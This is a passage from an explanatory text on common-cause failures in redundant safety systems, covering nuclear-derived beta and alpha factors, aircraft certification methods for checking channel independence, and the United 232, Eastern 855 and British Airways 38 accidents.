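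Outside the United States, several countries pool their reports in the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE). Håkansson and Johanson's data book for Nordic plants draws on it, using mostly Swedish, Finnish and German records. A single diesel generator fails to start at a rate of 1.31 × 10^-5 per hour, and comparing this with the rate for both generators in a pair gives a β of about 0.1.

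### Scoring a design

Designers of new equipment often have no failure records from which to estimate β. Part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a scoring method for such cases (IEC, 2010). Engineers answer a checklist about the design and its upkeep, with questions such as whether the channels' cables run separately, whether the channels use different technologies, and whether staff maintain them at different times. Each favourable answer earns points, and the total determines β.

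| Score | β for logic units | β for sensors and for final elements such as valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to just under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to just under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

Frequent automatic self-tests can justify a lower β for the failures they detect. A shared cause such as overheating often damages one channel some time before the other, so a test run in between can give warning. If any one of three channels is enough to perform the function, the standard halves β.

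Even the best score, a β of 0.5%, does not meet the aircraft target. With q = 10^-5, it gives a joint probability of 5 × 10^-8, which is fifty times the target, and a third channel would only reduce that to twenty-five times the target. The method also covers only hardware.

### Doubts about the estimates

The most obvious weakness is the small number of events. The NRC's database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001, including 25 complete failures, in which every component in the group failed outright. For 2017–2020 it has only 13 events, including 2 complete failures. Ma and colleagues warn that the estimates will become harder to make and may need a new method, although the decline looks like good news for reactor safety. For a pair of Nordic diesel generators, the 95th percentile of the shared failure rate is about 740,000 times the 5th percentile.

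Coding an event also takes judgement. Redundant pumps rarely fail at the same moment, so analysts have to decide whether two failures a few weeks apart had the same cause. Many events involve worn components that haven't quite failed. Analysts then divide the event between categories, so three degraded components might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

Even with the events settled, the result depends on how the plants tested their equipment. Some plants test all redundant components in one session, while others stagger the tests. If analysts assume staggered tests, each test of one component also counts as a chance to discover a shared failure, so the same number of shared failures is divided by more opportunities. Under the NRC's formulas, this cuts the shared failure probability to about a half for a pair of components and a third for a triple. Stott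 and colleagues consider the reduction an artefact. They recommend the formula for unstaggered tests whatever the actual schedule, though they accept that staggering may bring real benefits, for example because different people carry out the tests.

Plants also differ in design, maintenance and procedures, so a value from one may not suit another. Håkansson and Johanson warn against multiplying a generic alpha factor by a plant's own component failure rate, noting that the rate of failures from human error can be entirely unconnected to the single failure rate. For example, a plant with unusually reliable generators would get a proportionally low figure for shared failures, even if its mechanics were as likely as those elsewhere to misadjust all the generators.

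An NRC report says that uncertainties in the modelling could also, in some cases, overstate the potential for common-cause failure and affect regulatory decisions. Industry critics have objected to using one average for all causes. If salt water corroded a pump, they argue, the estimated chance that its partner is also damaged shouldn't count failures caused by maintenance mistakes. The laboratory has since produced separate values by cause and by type of component. Averages for environmental causes are two to three times the general ones, while those for pumps are 40–70% lower. But splitting the data leaves fewer events behind each value, and for now Ma and colleagues prefer the values by component type.

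These objections are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a β of 0.02 and one of 0.04. They do less to support leaving β out, which amounts to setting it to zero. With q = 10^-5 and a β of 0.04, the product rule gives a probability about 4,000 times too low. The differences between data sources are much smaller. Håkansson and Johanson compared American, German and Nordic figures for diesel generators failing to start and found them within a factor of ten of one another. For a reactor safety system, an estimate that rough is still much better than the product rule's.

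### Why aircraft certification makes little use of these models

NASA's Constellation programme, which aimed to return astronauts to the moon, required its risk analysts to model shared failures with alpha factors. The analysts could not agree on which testing assumption suited a spacecraft, so the programme let each project choose. Stott and colleagues point out that this could bias comparisons, because a design would look safer simply because its analysts had assumed staggered tests.

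In civil certification, by contrast, the FAA asks applicants to study whether the channels are independent, and applicants then multiply the channels' failure probabilities as though they are. The FAA's advisory circular doesn't prescribe a beta factor, and its example fault tree contains no event for shared failures.

One likely reason is the ban on catastrophic single failures, which in the FAA's reading also covers shared failures. A manufacturer that put a beta factor in the fault tree for a catastrophic condition would be documenting a violation. The ban doesn't cover less severe conditions, so a beta factor could in principle support an application there. For a hazardous condition, with a limit of 10^-7 per hour, two channels with q = 10^-5 and a β of 0.01 would just pass.

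The evidence would be a problem even if the law allowed it. The fleet described earlier, which flies 50 million hours with two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours, would have about 1,000 channel failures in its lifetime. Even if none of them were shared, the laboratory's method, with its nuclear prior, would give an α2 of 0.47/(22.9 + 1,000) = 0.00046 and a β of about 0.0009. The calculated joint probability would be 9 × 10^-9 per hour, nine times the target, and the data would be complete only when the last aircraft retired.

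Values from nuclear plants also may not apply well to aircraft. Much of the equipment in the NRC's database sits on standby between tests, while an airliner's generators run throughout the flight and a failure is usually obvious. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), a set of notes for a course on aircraft safety assessment, gives a rare comparison of predicted and observed failure rates in airline service. On one airliner with three electrical generation channels, each channel failed on average 9.5 × 10^-4 times per flight. The product rule predicts that all three would fail on 8.6 × 10^-10 of flights, but the observed rate was several hundred times higher.

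If "several hundred" means between 300 and 900, all three channels failed together on roughly 3 to 8 flights in 10 million. That is 0.03% to 0.08% of the failures of any one channel. The American reactor average for triples, from the worked example above, is 1.4%. Judging by this one type of aircraft, reactor values would overstate the shared fraction by a factor of about 20 to 50. The product rule was even less accurate. Some of its error may come from undetected faults, which the simple product ignores, but the notes give shared causes as the main reason. They also report significant differences for hydraulic systems.

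A maker would also learn little from a beta factor about what to change. The factor combines bad seals, crossed cables and overheated equipment bays in one number, so engineers can't calculate how moving a cable away from a hot duct would affect it. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates advise engineers to identify the shared causes and then remove or reduce them through design, manufacturing, maintenance and operating procedures. They also say that dissimilar equipment increases weight, costs more or reduces performance, so most designers have to use similar equipment in every channel and rely on close attention to detail.

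## How certification checks that channels are independent

Aircraft makers try to find shared causes of failure and design them out before an aircraft enters service. The FAA divides this search into three studies. Zonal safety analysis covers equipment that sits close together, and particular risk analysis covers outside events that could affect several systems. Common-mode analysis covers other ways the events under an AND gate could be connected, such as a design mistake shared by both channels.

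### Zones and outside events

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine the aircraft one area at a time, such as a wheel well or an equipment bay. They check the installation against the maker's standards, look for ways neighbouring systems could interfere with each other, and consider what mistakes a mechanic could make there. A fault that the aircraft could otherwise easily survive may be much worse in a crowded space, for example if a chafed cable sparks beside a hydraulic line. The FAA also wants engineers to allow for differences between installers, who may route a wiring harness differently or leave less clearance around it.

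A particular risk analysis starts from an event outside the systems, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike, lightning or a fluid leak. Engineers work out what the event could damage, immediately and through later effects. If debris from one tyre could cut the lines of both hydraulic systems, engineers might move or shield one of the lines.

Complete separation is sometimes impossible. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* (2025), a joint report by the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities, gives several reasons. The airframe may be too cramped, or a fragment from one engine may be able to reach another whatever the designers do. Moving a line away from one hazard can also put it in the path of another. The manufacturer then has to convince the authority that it has taken all practical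 precautions.

### Common-mode analysis, step by step

The current industry method is in Appendix M of ARP4761A, a set of safety assessment guidelines that the engineering society SAE International published in December 2023. All four authorities recognise the guidelines.

*Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace* (Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini, 2024) describes a simplified design with a pair of channels that can illustrate the method. The design has two flight control systems, each with a command processor and a monitor processor. The monitor compares its own calculations with those of the command processor and cuts off the system's output if they disagree. A selector then switches to the other system.

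Engineers start with the hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions and list the independence assumptions behind them, which the guidelines call independence principles. They find these under the AND gates, or equivalently in the minimal cut sets. In this design, one two-event cut set consists of failures of the same element in both command processors, so the principle is that these two elements are independent. Lanzani and colleagues note that the elements perform the same function and fail in the same way, and that a common failure would create a single point of failure.

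Engineers next prepare a questionnaire by adapting ARP4761A's general table of possible shared causes to their project. *Independence Requirement Analysis for Common-Mode Analysis of Aircraft System Safety* (Ruan, Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has a similar checklist, which includes power supplies, ventilation, software, materials, manufacturers, staff, procedures, radiation and vibration. For two computers, engineers could drop the questions about hydraulic power and add more detailed ones about software.

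They then apply the questionnaire to each principle, recording what a shared cause would do and what protects against it. For the two command processors, part of the result could look like this:

| Shared cause | Possible finding | Requirement that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | One supply feeds both processors | Give each system its own supply |
| Temperature | One fan cools both computers | Cool them separately, or show that they survive without the fan |
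| Software | Both processors run the same program | Add a backup mode with different requirements and software |
| Maintenance | One mechanic updates both on the same night | Test each system before the next flight |

If engineers find no shared cause that matters, they document the design features that support this conclusion. Otherwise they change the design or how the system is made, and the change becomes a requirement for whoever builds it.

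Some requirements concern equipment that the fault tree leaves out. In the design by Lanzani and colleagues, sensor signals must pass through analogue-to-digital converters, and available models can each handle several signals. Using fewer converters would reduce the amount of equipment, but the failure of one could then disable more of the system. The researchers' software calculated that the design needs four converters to prevent any of them from being a single point of failure.

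Lanzani and colleagues leave out physical location, installation procedures, suppliers and production batches, because a preliminary design doesn't specify them. Engineers therefore can't check for a shared bad batch, like the hydraulic seals in the earlier example, until they assess the finished design, when changes are likely to be more expensive.

### Four kinds of independence

Two channels can be independent in one respect and identical in another. The industry guidelines distinguish four kinds of independence.

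Physical independence means that distance or barriers keep one event from damaging both channels. Zonal and particular risk analyses deal mainly with this kind. Two identical computers at opposite ends of the aircraft are physically independent, but a programming mistake would still be in both.

Item development independence means that two hardware or software items differ in their design and implementation, which makes the same mistake less likely in both. For example, two teams could write programs in different languages for different processors. But if both teams work from the same incorrect requirement, their programs can be wrong in the same way.

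Functional independence addresses that problem by having the channels do different things. For example, wheel brakes and thrust reversers both slow an aircraft on the runway but have different requirements. The Certification Management Team does not accept the same requirement written once as text and once as a diagram. It recommends making the alternative function simpler than the main one, with fewer sensors, but concedes that clear criteria for how different two functions have to be are difficult to set.

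Process independence means that someone other than the author of a requirement or program checks it. This makes finding a mistake before certification more likely, but it does not limit the effects of a mistake that the checker misses.

### How independence lowers assurance levels

Development assurance has five levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no safety effect. Higher levels require more evidence and more independent checking. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 30 of which require process independence, and 69 at level B, 18 of which require it.

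To assign levels, engineers first identify functional failure sets. The slide presentation *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (FAA Software & AEH Conference, 2008) defines such a set as one member, or a specific group of members, whose anomalous behaviour leads to a failure condition. It resembles a minimal cut set, except that errors as well as random failures can cause the anomalous behaviour.

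A member that could cause a catastrophic condition by itself needs level A. If the set has two independent members, the guidelines allow the maker to develop both at level B, or one at level A and the other as low as level C, provided that neither needs a higher level for another reason. They allow this because a catastrophe would require something to go wrong in both. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* reports that the detailed instructions for assigning levels have moved from the guidelines on aircraft development to ARP4761A, which also contains the common-mode analysis they depend on.

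In comments published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, Airbus proposed that European guidance should recognise that manufacturers can take credit for system architecture when they assign levels.

A claim of independence can therefore reduce the scrutiny each channel receives during development, as well as justify multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. If the claim is wrong, two level B items could contain the same catastrophic error, and neither would have gone through the checks required of a single level A item.

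### The dispute over common errors

Authorities disagreed about how much protection development assurance provides. When a maker wants to sell an aircraft abroad, other authorities usually have to validate its certificate, and the industry complained that their different criteria for shared errors slowed validation. The hardest cases were fly-by-wire systems, in which computers turn the pilot's control movements into electrical commands.

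The central question was whether disciplined development makes errors unlikely enough, or whether the aircraft must also be able to survive an error that remains. Specialists from the four authorities met between February 2022 and April 2025 to agree on an answer. Their report was approved on 8 May 2025, according to the FAA's *Certification Management Team Secretariat Task Specific Team (CMTS TST)* page.

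The four authorities found that their regulations were equivalent. All four prohibit catastrophic single failures, and their guidance treats errors as a possible source of common-cause failures. But the guidance was not explicit about what should happen if one development error could cause a catastrophe.

The specialists distinguish error minimisation from error tolerance, and the report requires both. Minimisation makes it less likely that an error remains in the certified design, through development assurance, process independence and keeping the design simple. Tolerance limits the harm if an error remains and appears in service, for example by having a monitor detect the wrong output and switch to a different control mode.

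Engineers choose reliable pumps and still install more than one. By the same reasoning, more careful programming doesn't remove the need for protection against programming errors.

The authorities accept that complete tolerance of common development errors may be impractical for a system as complex as fly-by-wire, so they do not demand it. They expect the maker to minimise the parts of the design where such an error could be catastrophic, and they compare this with particular risks that nobody can fully eliminate. A shared development error that could destroy the aircraft can therefore remain possible if the maker justifies it, which is a notable concession given the ban on catastrophic single failures.

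### Error fault trees and the flap example

The maker first has to find the places where a common error could matter. One method is to draw a separate fault tree, without probabilities, whose basic events are development errors. Engineers also work upwards from individual components, since a shared resource can be easy to miss when working down from the top.

The report illustrates the method with a hypothetical system that controls the flaps, which are high-lift surfaces on the wings. A command lane drives the flap motor, a monitor lane has to enable it, and each lane sends its own signal to the flap brakes. One catastrophic failure condition is that the flaps stop working and the crew gets no warning.

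At the top of the tree, an AND gate joins the loss of the flaps and the loss of the warning. Errors that affect the motor, the brakes or the measured position of the pilot's lever can cause the loss of the flaps. Errors in the cockpit alerting system, in fault reporting or in the monitor that detects flap problems can cause the loss of the warning. Combining these branches produces functional failure sets. For each set, engineers ask whether one error could account for all its members.

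The report gives sample evaluations of several sets. The last three in this table concern other failure conditions of the same system, such as flaps that extend without a command.

| Errors considered | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Requirement errors in the motor command and the cockpit alerting system | Acceptable: the systems have different functions and suppliers |
| Software errors in the command lane's brake release and the monitor lane's fault reporting | Acceptable: the functions, development processes and processors differ |
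| A software error and a processor error in the monitor lane | Acceptable: a common error is not realistic |
| Processor errors that disable the monitor lane's brake release and its detection of unresponsive flaps | Unacceptable: both functions depend on one processor |
| Errors in identical input/output chips that corrupt flap position data in both lanes | Acceptable: the flight controls detect corrupted data and use a safe default |
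| An error in the design of the flap lever's position sensors | No tolerance, but the sensors are simple enough to analyse and test fully |
| An error in the data bus protocol | Justified by long service elsewhere without significant problems |

The two events in the unacceptable set amount to one, because a single design error in the monitor lane's processor could both keep the brakes from releasing and hide the fact that the flaps aren't moving. The maker would have to change the architecture or add other protection. The error in the identical chips is common to both lanes, but a check outside the chips contains its effect.

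The authorities say these entries are illustrations and do not set policy on what they would accept. Some would need more support in a real application. Using different suppliers, for instance, is a good defence against two teams independently making the same mistake, but the aircraft maker could give both suppliers the same incorrect requirement. The report says that errors can enter at every level, from the whole aircraft down to a single item, and that the assessment has to address all of them.

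The result of the independence check also depends on how finely engineers divide the system. If they treat the flight computer as one function, they may miss an error shared by the normal control mode and the switch to the backup mode. If they divide the control software into individual filters and limiters, each piece may look simple enough to be free of errors, but the most likely errors are in how the pieces interact.

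### Coverage and residual exposure

For each weak point, engineers state which errors and effects the protection covers and which it doesn't. Using different compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, protects two lanes from a compiler error but not from an error in the source code or the requirements. A monitor may work only in certain phases of flight. The authorities prefer high-level protection, such as a monitor of the whole aircraft's behaviour, because it can catch errors from many sources. The monitor must not contain the same error as the function it checks.

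Extra monitors and alternative channels make the system more complex, and complexity leads to errors. The authorities accept this and require makers to examine each new protection as a possible source of errors. But they argue that a fly-by-wire system is already so complex that the addition may matter little by comparison, and that each error should have less severe effects in a more tolerant design. This argument seems reasonable for a simple, independent backup, but less convincing for a monitor that needs nearly as much software as the function it checks.

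Whatever the protections don't cover is residual exposure. The maker has to identify it, explain why further protection would be impractical, and justify leaving it. The report discusses four kinds of supporting argument, none of which counts as error tolerance:

- Service history can support a widely used component, such as a standard data interface, but not normally a whole system. The earlier uses have to be similar to the new one.
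- Simplicity counts only if engineers can test and analyse the item under all foreseeable conditions. If they need an extensive investigation to show that something is simple, the authorities conclude that it isn't.
- Additional testing can find more errors, but nobody can test every state of a complex system.
- Pilots can sometimes intervene, but a procedure requires a well-defined scenario. If the maker knows the scenario that well, it can usually build in a better protection.

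The assessment leaves out very simple electronic parts, such as resistors and capacitors, because manufacturers can test them fully and have long experience with them. It always includes complex processors and programmable chips. The report also leaves manufacturing errors for later work, although some authorities are increasingly concerned about them.

### Why the assessment has no numbers

The authorities insist that development errors appear in these fault trees without probabilities, and that nobody try to quantify coverage. They don't fully explain why, but they note that developers probably did not anticipate the conditions that expose an error. Engineers can't estimate how often conditions they don't know about will occur.

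Multiplying the error probabilities of two programs would also be circular, because it assumes that their errors are independent, which the analysis is supposed to check. To avoid that assumption, engineers would need the probability that the second program is wrong when the first one is.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review from the British defence laboratory Dstl, found no standard way to assess how much protection a given approach to software diversity provides. It notes that DO-178C describes the degree of difference between two programs as usually not measurable. Experiments have found that separately written programs share more errors than they would if their errors were independent.

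Without a number to decide by, the assessment is, in the authorities' words, "inherently subjective and guided by experienced judgment". Engineers have to decide how finely to divide the system, whether two functions differ enough, and whether another protection is feasible with current technology. The report offers considerations but sets no threshold for passing. It advises manufacturers to discuss the assessment with their authority early, before the architecture becomes difficult to change.

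The four authorities now agree on the method, the terms and the documents they expect. They concede that they can't fully harmonise which results are acceptable without being too prescriptive, so two of them could still reach different conclusions from the same assessment. The manufacturer can at least see which weak point they disagree about, which would be much harder if they disagreed about a single estimated probability.

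### Deriving independence requirements from models

Large systems have too many cut sets to examine easily by hand, so Lanzani and colleagues automated the first part of common-mode analysis. They used the modelling language AltaRica to describe how each component fails and how the effects spread. Software then calculated the minimal cut sets and extracted every pair of components that had to be independent.

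The design with two flight control systems produced 657 independence requirements for engineers to check. A version with three systems produced 1,607, and more than 100,000 minimal cut sets for one failure condition. But no single failure could make the three-system design send erroneous data, which would be catastrophic. Either of two single failures could do so in the two-system design, which would not be acceptable on a conventional civil aircraft.

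The software sorts the requirements by the size of the smallest cut set containing each pair. Pairs from two-event sets come first, because a cause shared by both events can produce the failure condition by itself. The larger design has 601 such pairs and the smaller one has 628, though its full list is much shorter.

It also attaches preliminary notes to each pair, and some could mislead an engineer who relied on them too heavily. One note is that there is no reason to suspect a common failure if two components perform different functions, but such components can still share a power supply. Another is that an internal shared cause won't make one component go silent while the other sends wrong data, but one cause can make two components fail in different ways. Lanzani and colleagues describe the notes as early assumptions that do not demonstrate compliance.

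Ruan and colleagues applied a similar method to one primary flight computer. They recorded how failures spread among its 13 components and interfaces in a table, with a one wherever a failure can pass from one to another and a zero elsewhere. Their algorithm finds points where two failures must combine, traces both paths backwards, and picks out components on the two paths that have the same type or label. One of the resulting pairs was a processor in one lane and a programmable chip in the other. The two share a module, and therefore a power supply and working environment, so they needed an independence requirement even though they are different types of component.

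The method produced the same eight requirements as a conventional fault tree. This agreement shows that the search works on a small example, but it is weak evidence that the list of requirements is complete. The researchers generated the fault tree from the same model, so any connection missing from the model would be missing from both results. They acknowledge that the model may not capture all physical interactions.

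The algorithm did not remove the need for judgement. The paper's text concludes that two programmable chips in different modules need no independence requirement, but its results table includes one for them. Engineers still have to label the components from the common-mode checklist. If they gave two chips different types and labels without knowing that both contained the same licensed circuit design, the algorithm would not connect them.

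## Accidents in which one physical cause reached every channel

Official accident reports show that a cause nobody allowed for can defeat redundancy. In the three cases below, flying debris, a repeated maintenance mistake and ice each disabled every channel of a vital system. All three aircraft met the certification rules of their time, and a fault tree that combined only independent failures would have given each accident a negligible probability.

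### United Airlines 232

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when the engine in its tail broke apart. All three hydraulic systems drained, and the pilots could no longer move any control surface. They steered with the thrust of the two wing engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, including a passenger who died a month later.

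*United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the official accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the aircraft's hydraulic design. A different engine drove each hydraulic system through a main pump and a reserve pump. If an engine stopped, motors could transfer power from one system to another without mixing their fluid, and electric pumps could drive system 3. One working system was enough to fly and land. But all these pumps needed fluid, and the aircraft had no manual backup controls.

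The designers had considered the danger of flying engine parts. They ran system 1's lines along the left side of the fuselage and system 3's along the right. They kept system 2 away from the wing engines and limited how far back system 3 ran in the tail, so that fragments from the tail engine would be less likely to hit it. But all three systems had to reach the tail because the elevators, which pitch the nose up and down, are there.

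In 1970, the FAA required the maker, Douglas, to minimise hazardous damage from a bursting engine rotor. Douglas replied on 1 July that it had isolated the engines and their systems from one another, so the probability of one failure affecting the other engines was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this 16 days later. The agency had not yet adopted numerical limits for such terms, and it did not publish a method for analysing engine fragments until 1988. Douglas, the FAA and United also considered a total loss of hydraulic control too unlikely to need an emergency procedure.

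The shared cause was a small brittle spot in the tail engine's fan disk, the titanium hub that holds the large blades at the front. The spot was already there when the disk left the factory in 1971, and a crack grew from it over 15,503 flights. A United inspector missed the crack 760 flights before the accident, when it was about half an inch long. When the disk broke, its pieces tore through the engine casing. The certification rules had required the casing to contain a single broken blade, but not a broken disk.

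Fragments cut the lines of systems 1 and 3 in the right half of the horizontal tail, where investigators found traces of titanium on the severed pipes. System 2 failed because some of its parts sat on the tail engine, directly below the fan, and the engine's breakup tore them off.

Write H1, H2 and H3 for separate failures of the three systems. The original AND gate would have contained only their product, H1H2H3. Adding an event D, for debris that drains all three systems, gives

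D + H1H2H3

If each system failed independently on one flight in 100,000, the product would be 10^-15, so nearly all the risk would come from D.

D requires a disk to burst and its fragments to reach every system. Suppose a tail engine bursts once in 10 million flight hours. To keep D at 10^-9 per hour, the fragments must disable all three systems in no more than one burst in 100. The NTSB counted 52 disk failures on commercial aircraft between 1976 and 1983, and 15 of them caused significant or severe damage. Such damage doesn't necessarily include the hydraulics, but a limit of one in 100 would be hard to guarantee with that record.

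The ban on catastrophic single failures exempts bursting rotors. Designers only have to minimise the hazard, so an event like D can legally remain possible in a certified aircraft.

The earlier accidents the NTSB reviewed only partly support its view that adding more hydraulic systems has no inherent safety advantage. A Boeing 747 that hit an approach-light structure in 1971 and a Lockheed L-1011 whose tail engine threw out its fan in 1981 each lost three of four hydraulic systems, and both landed safely on the fourth. In 1985, a badly repaired bulkhead burst on a 747 in Japan and disabled all four systems, and more than 500 people died. A fourth system can evidently save an aircraft, but only if it runs where the damage doesn't reach. The NTSB recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power.

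In 1990, the FAA ordered airlines to fit a shutoff valve to hydraulic system 3 of every DC-10, ahead of the horizontal tail. The valve closes automatically if the fluid level falls too low. Debris could still cut the lines behind the valve, but the fluid ahead of it would stay in the system, and the pilots could still use some of the ailerons and move the horizontal tail slowly.

### Eastern Air Lines 855

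On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. About 19 minutes later, a warning light showed low oil pressure in engine 2, the tail engine. The crew shut it down and turned back. Engine 3 stopped at 9:28 and engine 1 at 9:33, and the aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted engine 2. They landed on that engine alone, and nobody was hurt. Engine 2 contained even less oil than the two that had stopped, according to the NTSB's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., Lockheed L-1011, N334EA, Miami International Airport* (1984).

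The aircraft had three engines, each with its own oil. The night before, mechanics had replaced the master chip detector in each engine. This magnetic plug collects metal particles, an early sign of wear, from the oil. Each plug should have had two O-ring seals, either of which was enough to stop a leak, but all six were missing.

The engine's designers had protected it against a mechanic leaving out the plug altogether. In that case, a valve closed, and the oil leaked so slowly that the warning light came on only after about five hours. But a plug without seals held the valve open, and engines 1 and 3 each lost about 15 quarts (14 litres) of oil in little more than half an hour.

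Eastern's procedure required mechanics to fit new seals every time. In practice, they usually collected plugs with the seals already on from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one mechanic took three plugs from the stockroom, in sealed bags with tags marking them as serviceable. He fitted one each to engines 1 and 3 and gave the third to a colleague, who fitted it to engine 2. Both men assumed the seals were on.

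The mechanics then checked for leaks by turning each engine with its starter for about 10 seconds, and saw no oil. Eastern later found that a leak took about 20 seconds to show, so the check was too short on all three engines.

When all three oil gauges read zero in flight, the crew told air traffic control that the chance of this really happening was "almost nil". The captain later put it at "one in millions". They suspected a shared electrical fault in the gauges, a reasonable guess for anyone who believed the engines were independent.

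Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 plugs since October 1981. In that time it had recorded four other incidents with missing seals, or about one for every 25,000 plugs. If omissions on the three engines were independent, the product rule would predict all three together on about one maintenance visit in 16 trillion. Eastern had made roughly 33,000 such visits, assuming three plugs each time. One accident can't establish a reliable rate, but the product rule was clearly wrong by an enormous factor.

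Before the accident, the AND gate for a total loss of thrust would have contained E1E2E3, the separate failures of the three engines. The missing event, M, is a night on which mechanics leave the seals off all three:

M + E1E2E3

Unlike the burst disk, M consists of three separate omissions. They were likely to happen together because the plugs came from the same stockroom, the mechanics had the same habit, and the leak check was too short on every engine. The earlier calculation for harsh flights applies here, with an unusual night in the workshop in place of bad weather. The omission was rare on average but close to certain that night. M would also have no number in a real fault tree, because it consists of mechanics' errors.

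More frequent inspection had made the problem worse. Until September 1981, Eastern checked the plugs about every 90 flight hours. After several engines of this type failed, the manufacturer recommended a check about every 25 hours, and Eastern chose 22. This gave earlier warning of wear, but mechanics now opened the oil systems of all three engines about four times as often, usually in a single visit. A fault tree would show the benefit of the shorter interval but omit the added opportunities for a shared mistake unless an analyst put them in.

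Eastern had had 12 incidents with these plugs or their seals in the previous 20 months, and eight of them had led a crew to shut down one engine. The airline changed its procedure after the first few, but then blamed individual mechanics and disciplined or retrained them. The FAA's inspector agreed. The NTSB's letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), criticised the agency for treating the incidents as unconnected and so overlooking a serious safety problem. Each flight had landed safely because its other engines kept running, which made it easy to miss that the same mistake could affect those engines too.

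After the accident, Eastern attached separately packed seals to each plug's package, so that mechanics had to fit them. It also lengthened the leak check to at least 30 seconds. The NTSB reported no further engine shutdowns from this cause.

### British Airways 38

On 17 January 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 was about to land at London Heathrow after a ten-and-a-half-hour flight from Beijing. At 720 feet, the automatic throttle called for more power, but the right engine's power fell instead. The left engine did the same seven seconds later, and the aircraft came down about 330 metres short of the runway, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2010). One passenger was seriously injured, and the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

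A 777 can fly on either of its two engines. Each engine has its own heat exchanger, which uses hot engine oil to warm the fuel and cools the oil in the process. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reports that in one accident, ice broke loose from the fuel pipes and covered the heat exchangers of both engines, restricting the flow of fuel.

Jet fuel naturally contains a little water. The AAIB found that ice formed from this water during a long period of low fuel flow, while parts of the fuel system were in what it called the "sticky range" of temperatures (reprinted in Aircrew Buzz, 2010). Tests showed that a large amount of soft ice could block the heat exchanger if the fuel was colder than −10°C and flowing faster than at idle, so the danger was greatest when the pilots needed power.

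The AAIB called this explanation probable. The timing of the failures also points to a shared cause. Two failures at random moments in a ten-and-a-half-hour flight would occur within seven seconds of each other only about once in 2,700 times.

The heat exchanger met its certification requirements. Those requirements didn't cover this kind of blockage because, in the AAIB's words, "the risk was unrecognised at that time". An analyst would therefore have had no reason to add ice to the AND gate, which would have contained only E1E2, the separate failures of the two engines. With the missing event, I, it becomes

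I + E1E2

Here I is a flight on which ice collects in both fuel systems and then blocks both heat exchangers. The two engines had separate pipes, but they had flown through the same cold air for the same number of hours, and the automatic throttle demanded more power from both at the same time. Under these shared conditions, the identical heat exchangers were likely to respond in the same way.

The AAIB made nine safety recommendations in its final report, according to AIN's *Final Accident Report Cites Boeing 777 Fuel Icing, Recommends Landing Gear Review* (2010). The engine maker, Rolls-Royce, redesigned the heat exchanger so that ice would be less likely to block it.

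### Which checks and remedies apply

Each of the three checks used in certification today could in principle catch at least one of these causes, but the checks depend on what engineers already know.

| Accident | Check most likely to find the cause | What engineers would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| United 232 | Particular risk analysis, helped by zonal safety analysis of the tail | How large the fragments are and where they can fly |
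| Eastern 855 | Common-mode analysis | How mechanics really do the work |
| British Airways 38 | Common-mode analysis, through its questions about temperature | That soft ice can collect and block a heat exchanger |

Engineers now routinely consider a burst engine, so the United accident is the easiest of the three to foresee, but they can still misjudge the number, size and spread of the fragments. The FAA's 1988 guidance assumed that a disk breaks into three pieces and that only one of them penetrates the aircraft. The DC-10's disk broke into two main pieces, and both left the engine. The NTSB warned that the FAA's fragment spread angles might be too narrow for pieces that large.

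A common-mode analysis of the L-1011 could have led to a plug that wouldn't fit without its seals. But the manufacturer could hardly have predicted that an airline would store plugs with the seals already fitted, or that mechanics would run the leak check for only 10 seconds. Airlines have to look for such shared causes themselves, treating incidents that affect only one engine as warnings.

The 777 is the hardest case because an engineer who asked whether the cold could affect both fuel systems would have correctly found that both met the icing requirements, and would probably have investigated no further.

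Physical separation protects against causes with a limited reach. The DC-10's shutoff valve applies this principle by keeping some of the fluid away from the area that fragments from the tail engine are likely to hit. Separation did not protect the L-1011's engines, one on each wing and a third in the tail, because the mechanics worked on all three.

Staggered maintenance addresses that problem. If Eastern had replaced the plug in only one engine per visit, the missing seals would have disabled only that engine on the next flight, and the crew could have landed on the other two. The method works best when a mistake shows up before the next engine is serviced. It protects less well against a slow fault, which could be present in every engine before the first one fails. It also requires more maintenance visits.

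The Flight Safety Foundation (1999) recommended staggered schedules and repeated checks of finished work because the same people often serviced every engine in one maintenance visit. For extended operations (ETOPS), in which twin-engine aircraft fly more than an hour from a suitable airport, US law now bars airlines from working on two identical or similar important systems in the same visit if a mistake could make them fail (14 CFR § 121.374, 2024).

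AviationHunt's *EDTO Maintenance Dispatch & Continued Airworthiness*, a guide for maintenance staff, explains that when airlines can't avoid such work, they may assign a different technician to each engine or have a second person supervise a single technician. They also have to verify the work afterwards.

Eastern 855 is a good reason to doubt the first exception, because a different mechanic worked on engine 2 and made the same mistake as his colleague. Assigning different people can prevent mistakes that come from one person's tiredness or misunderstanding, but these two had the same habits and used parts from the same stockroom. The verification therefore matters a great deal, and at Eastern it was too short to reveal the leaks. The American ETOPS maintenance requirements wouldn't cover an L-1011 even today, because they don't apply to aircraft with three or four engines, according to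 a training course from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency.

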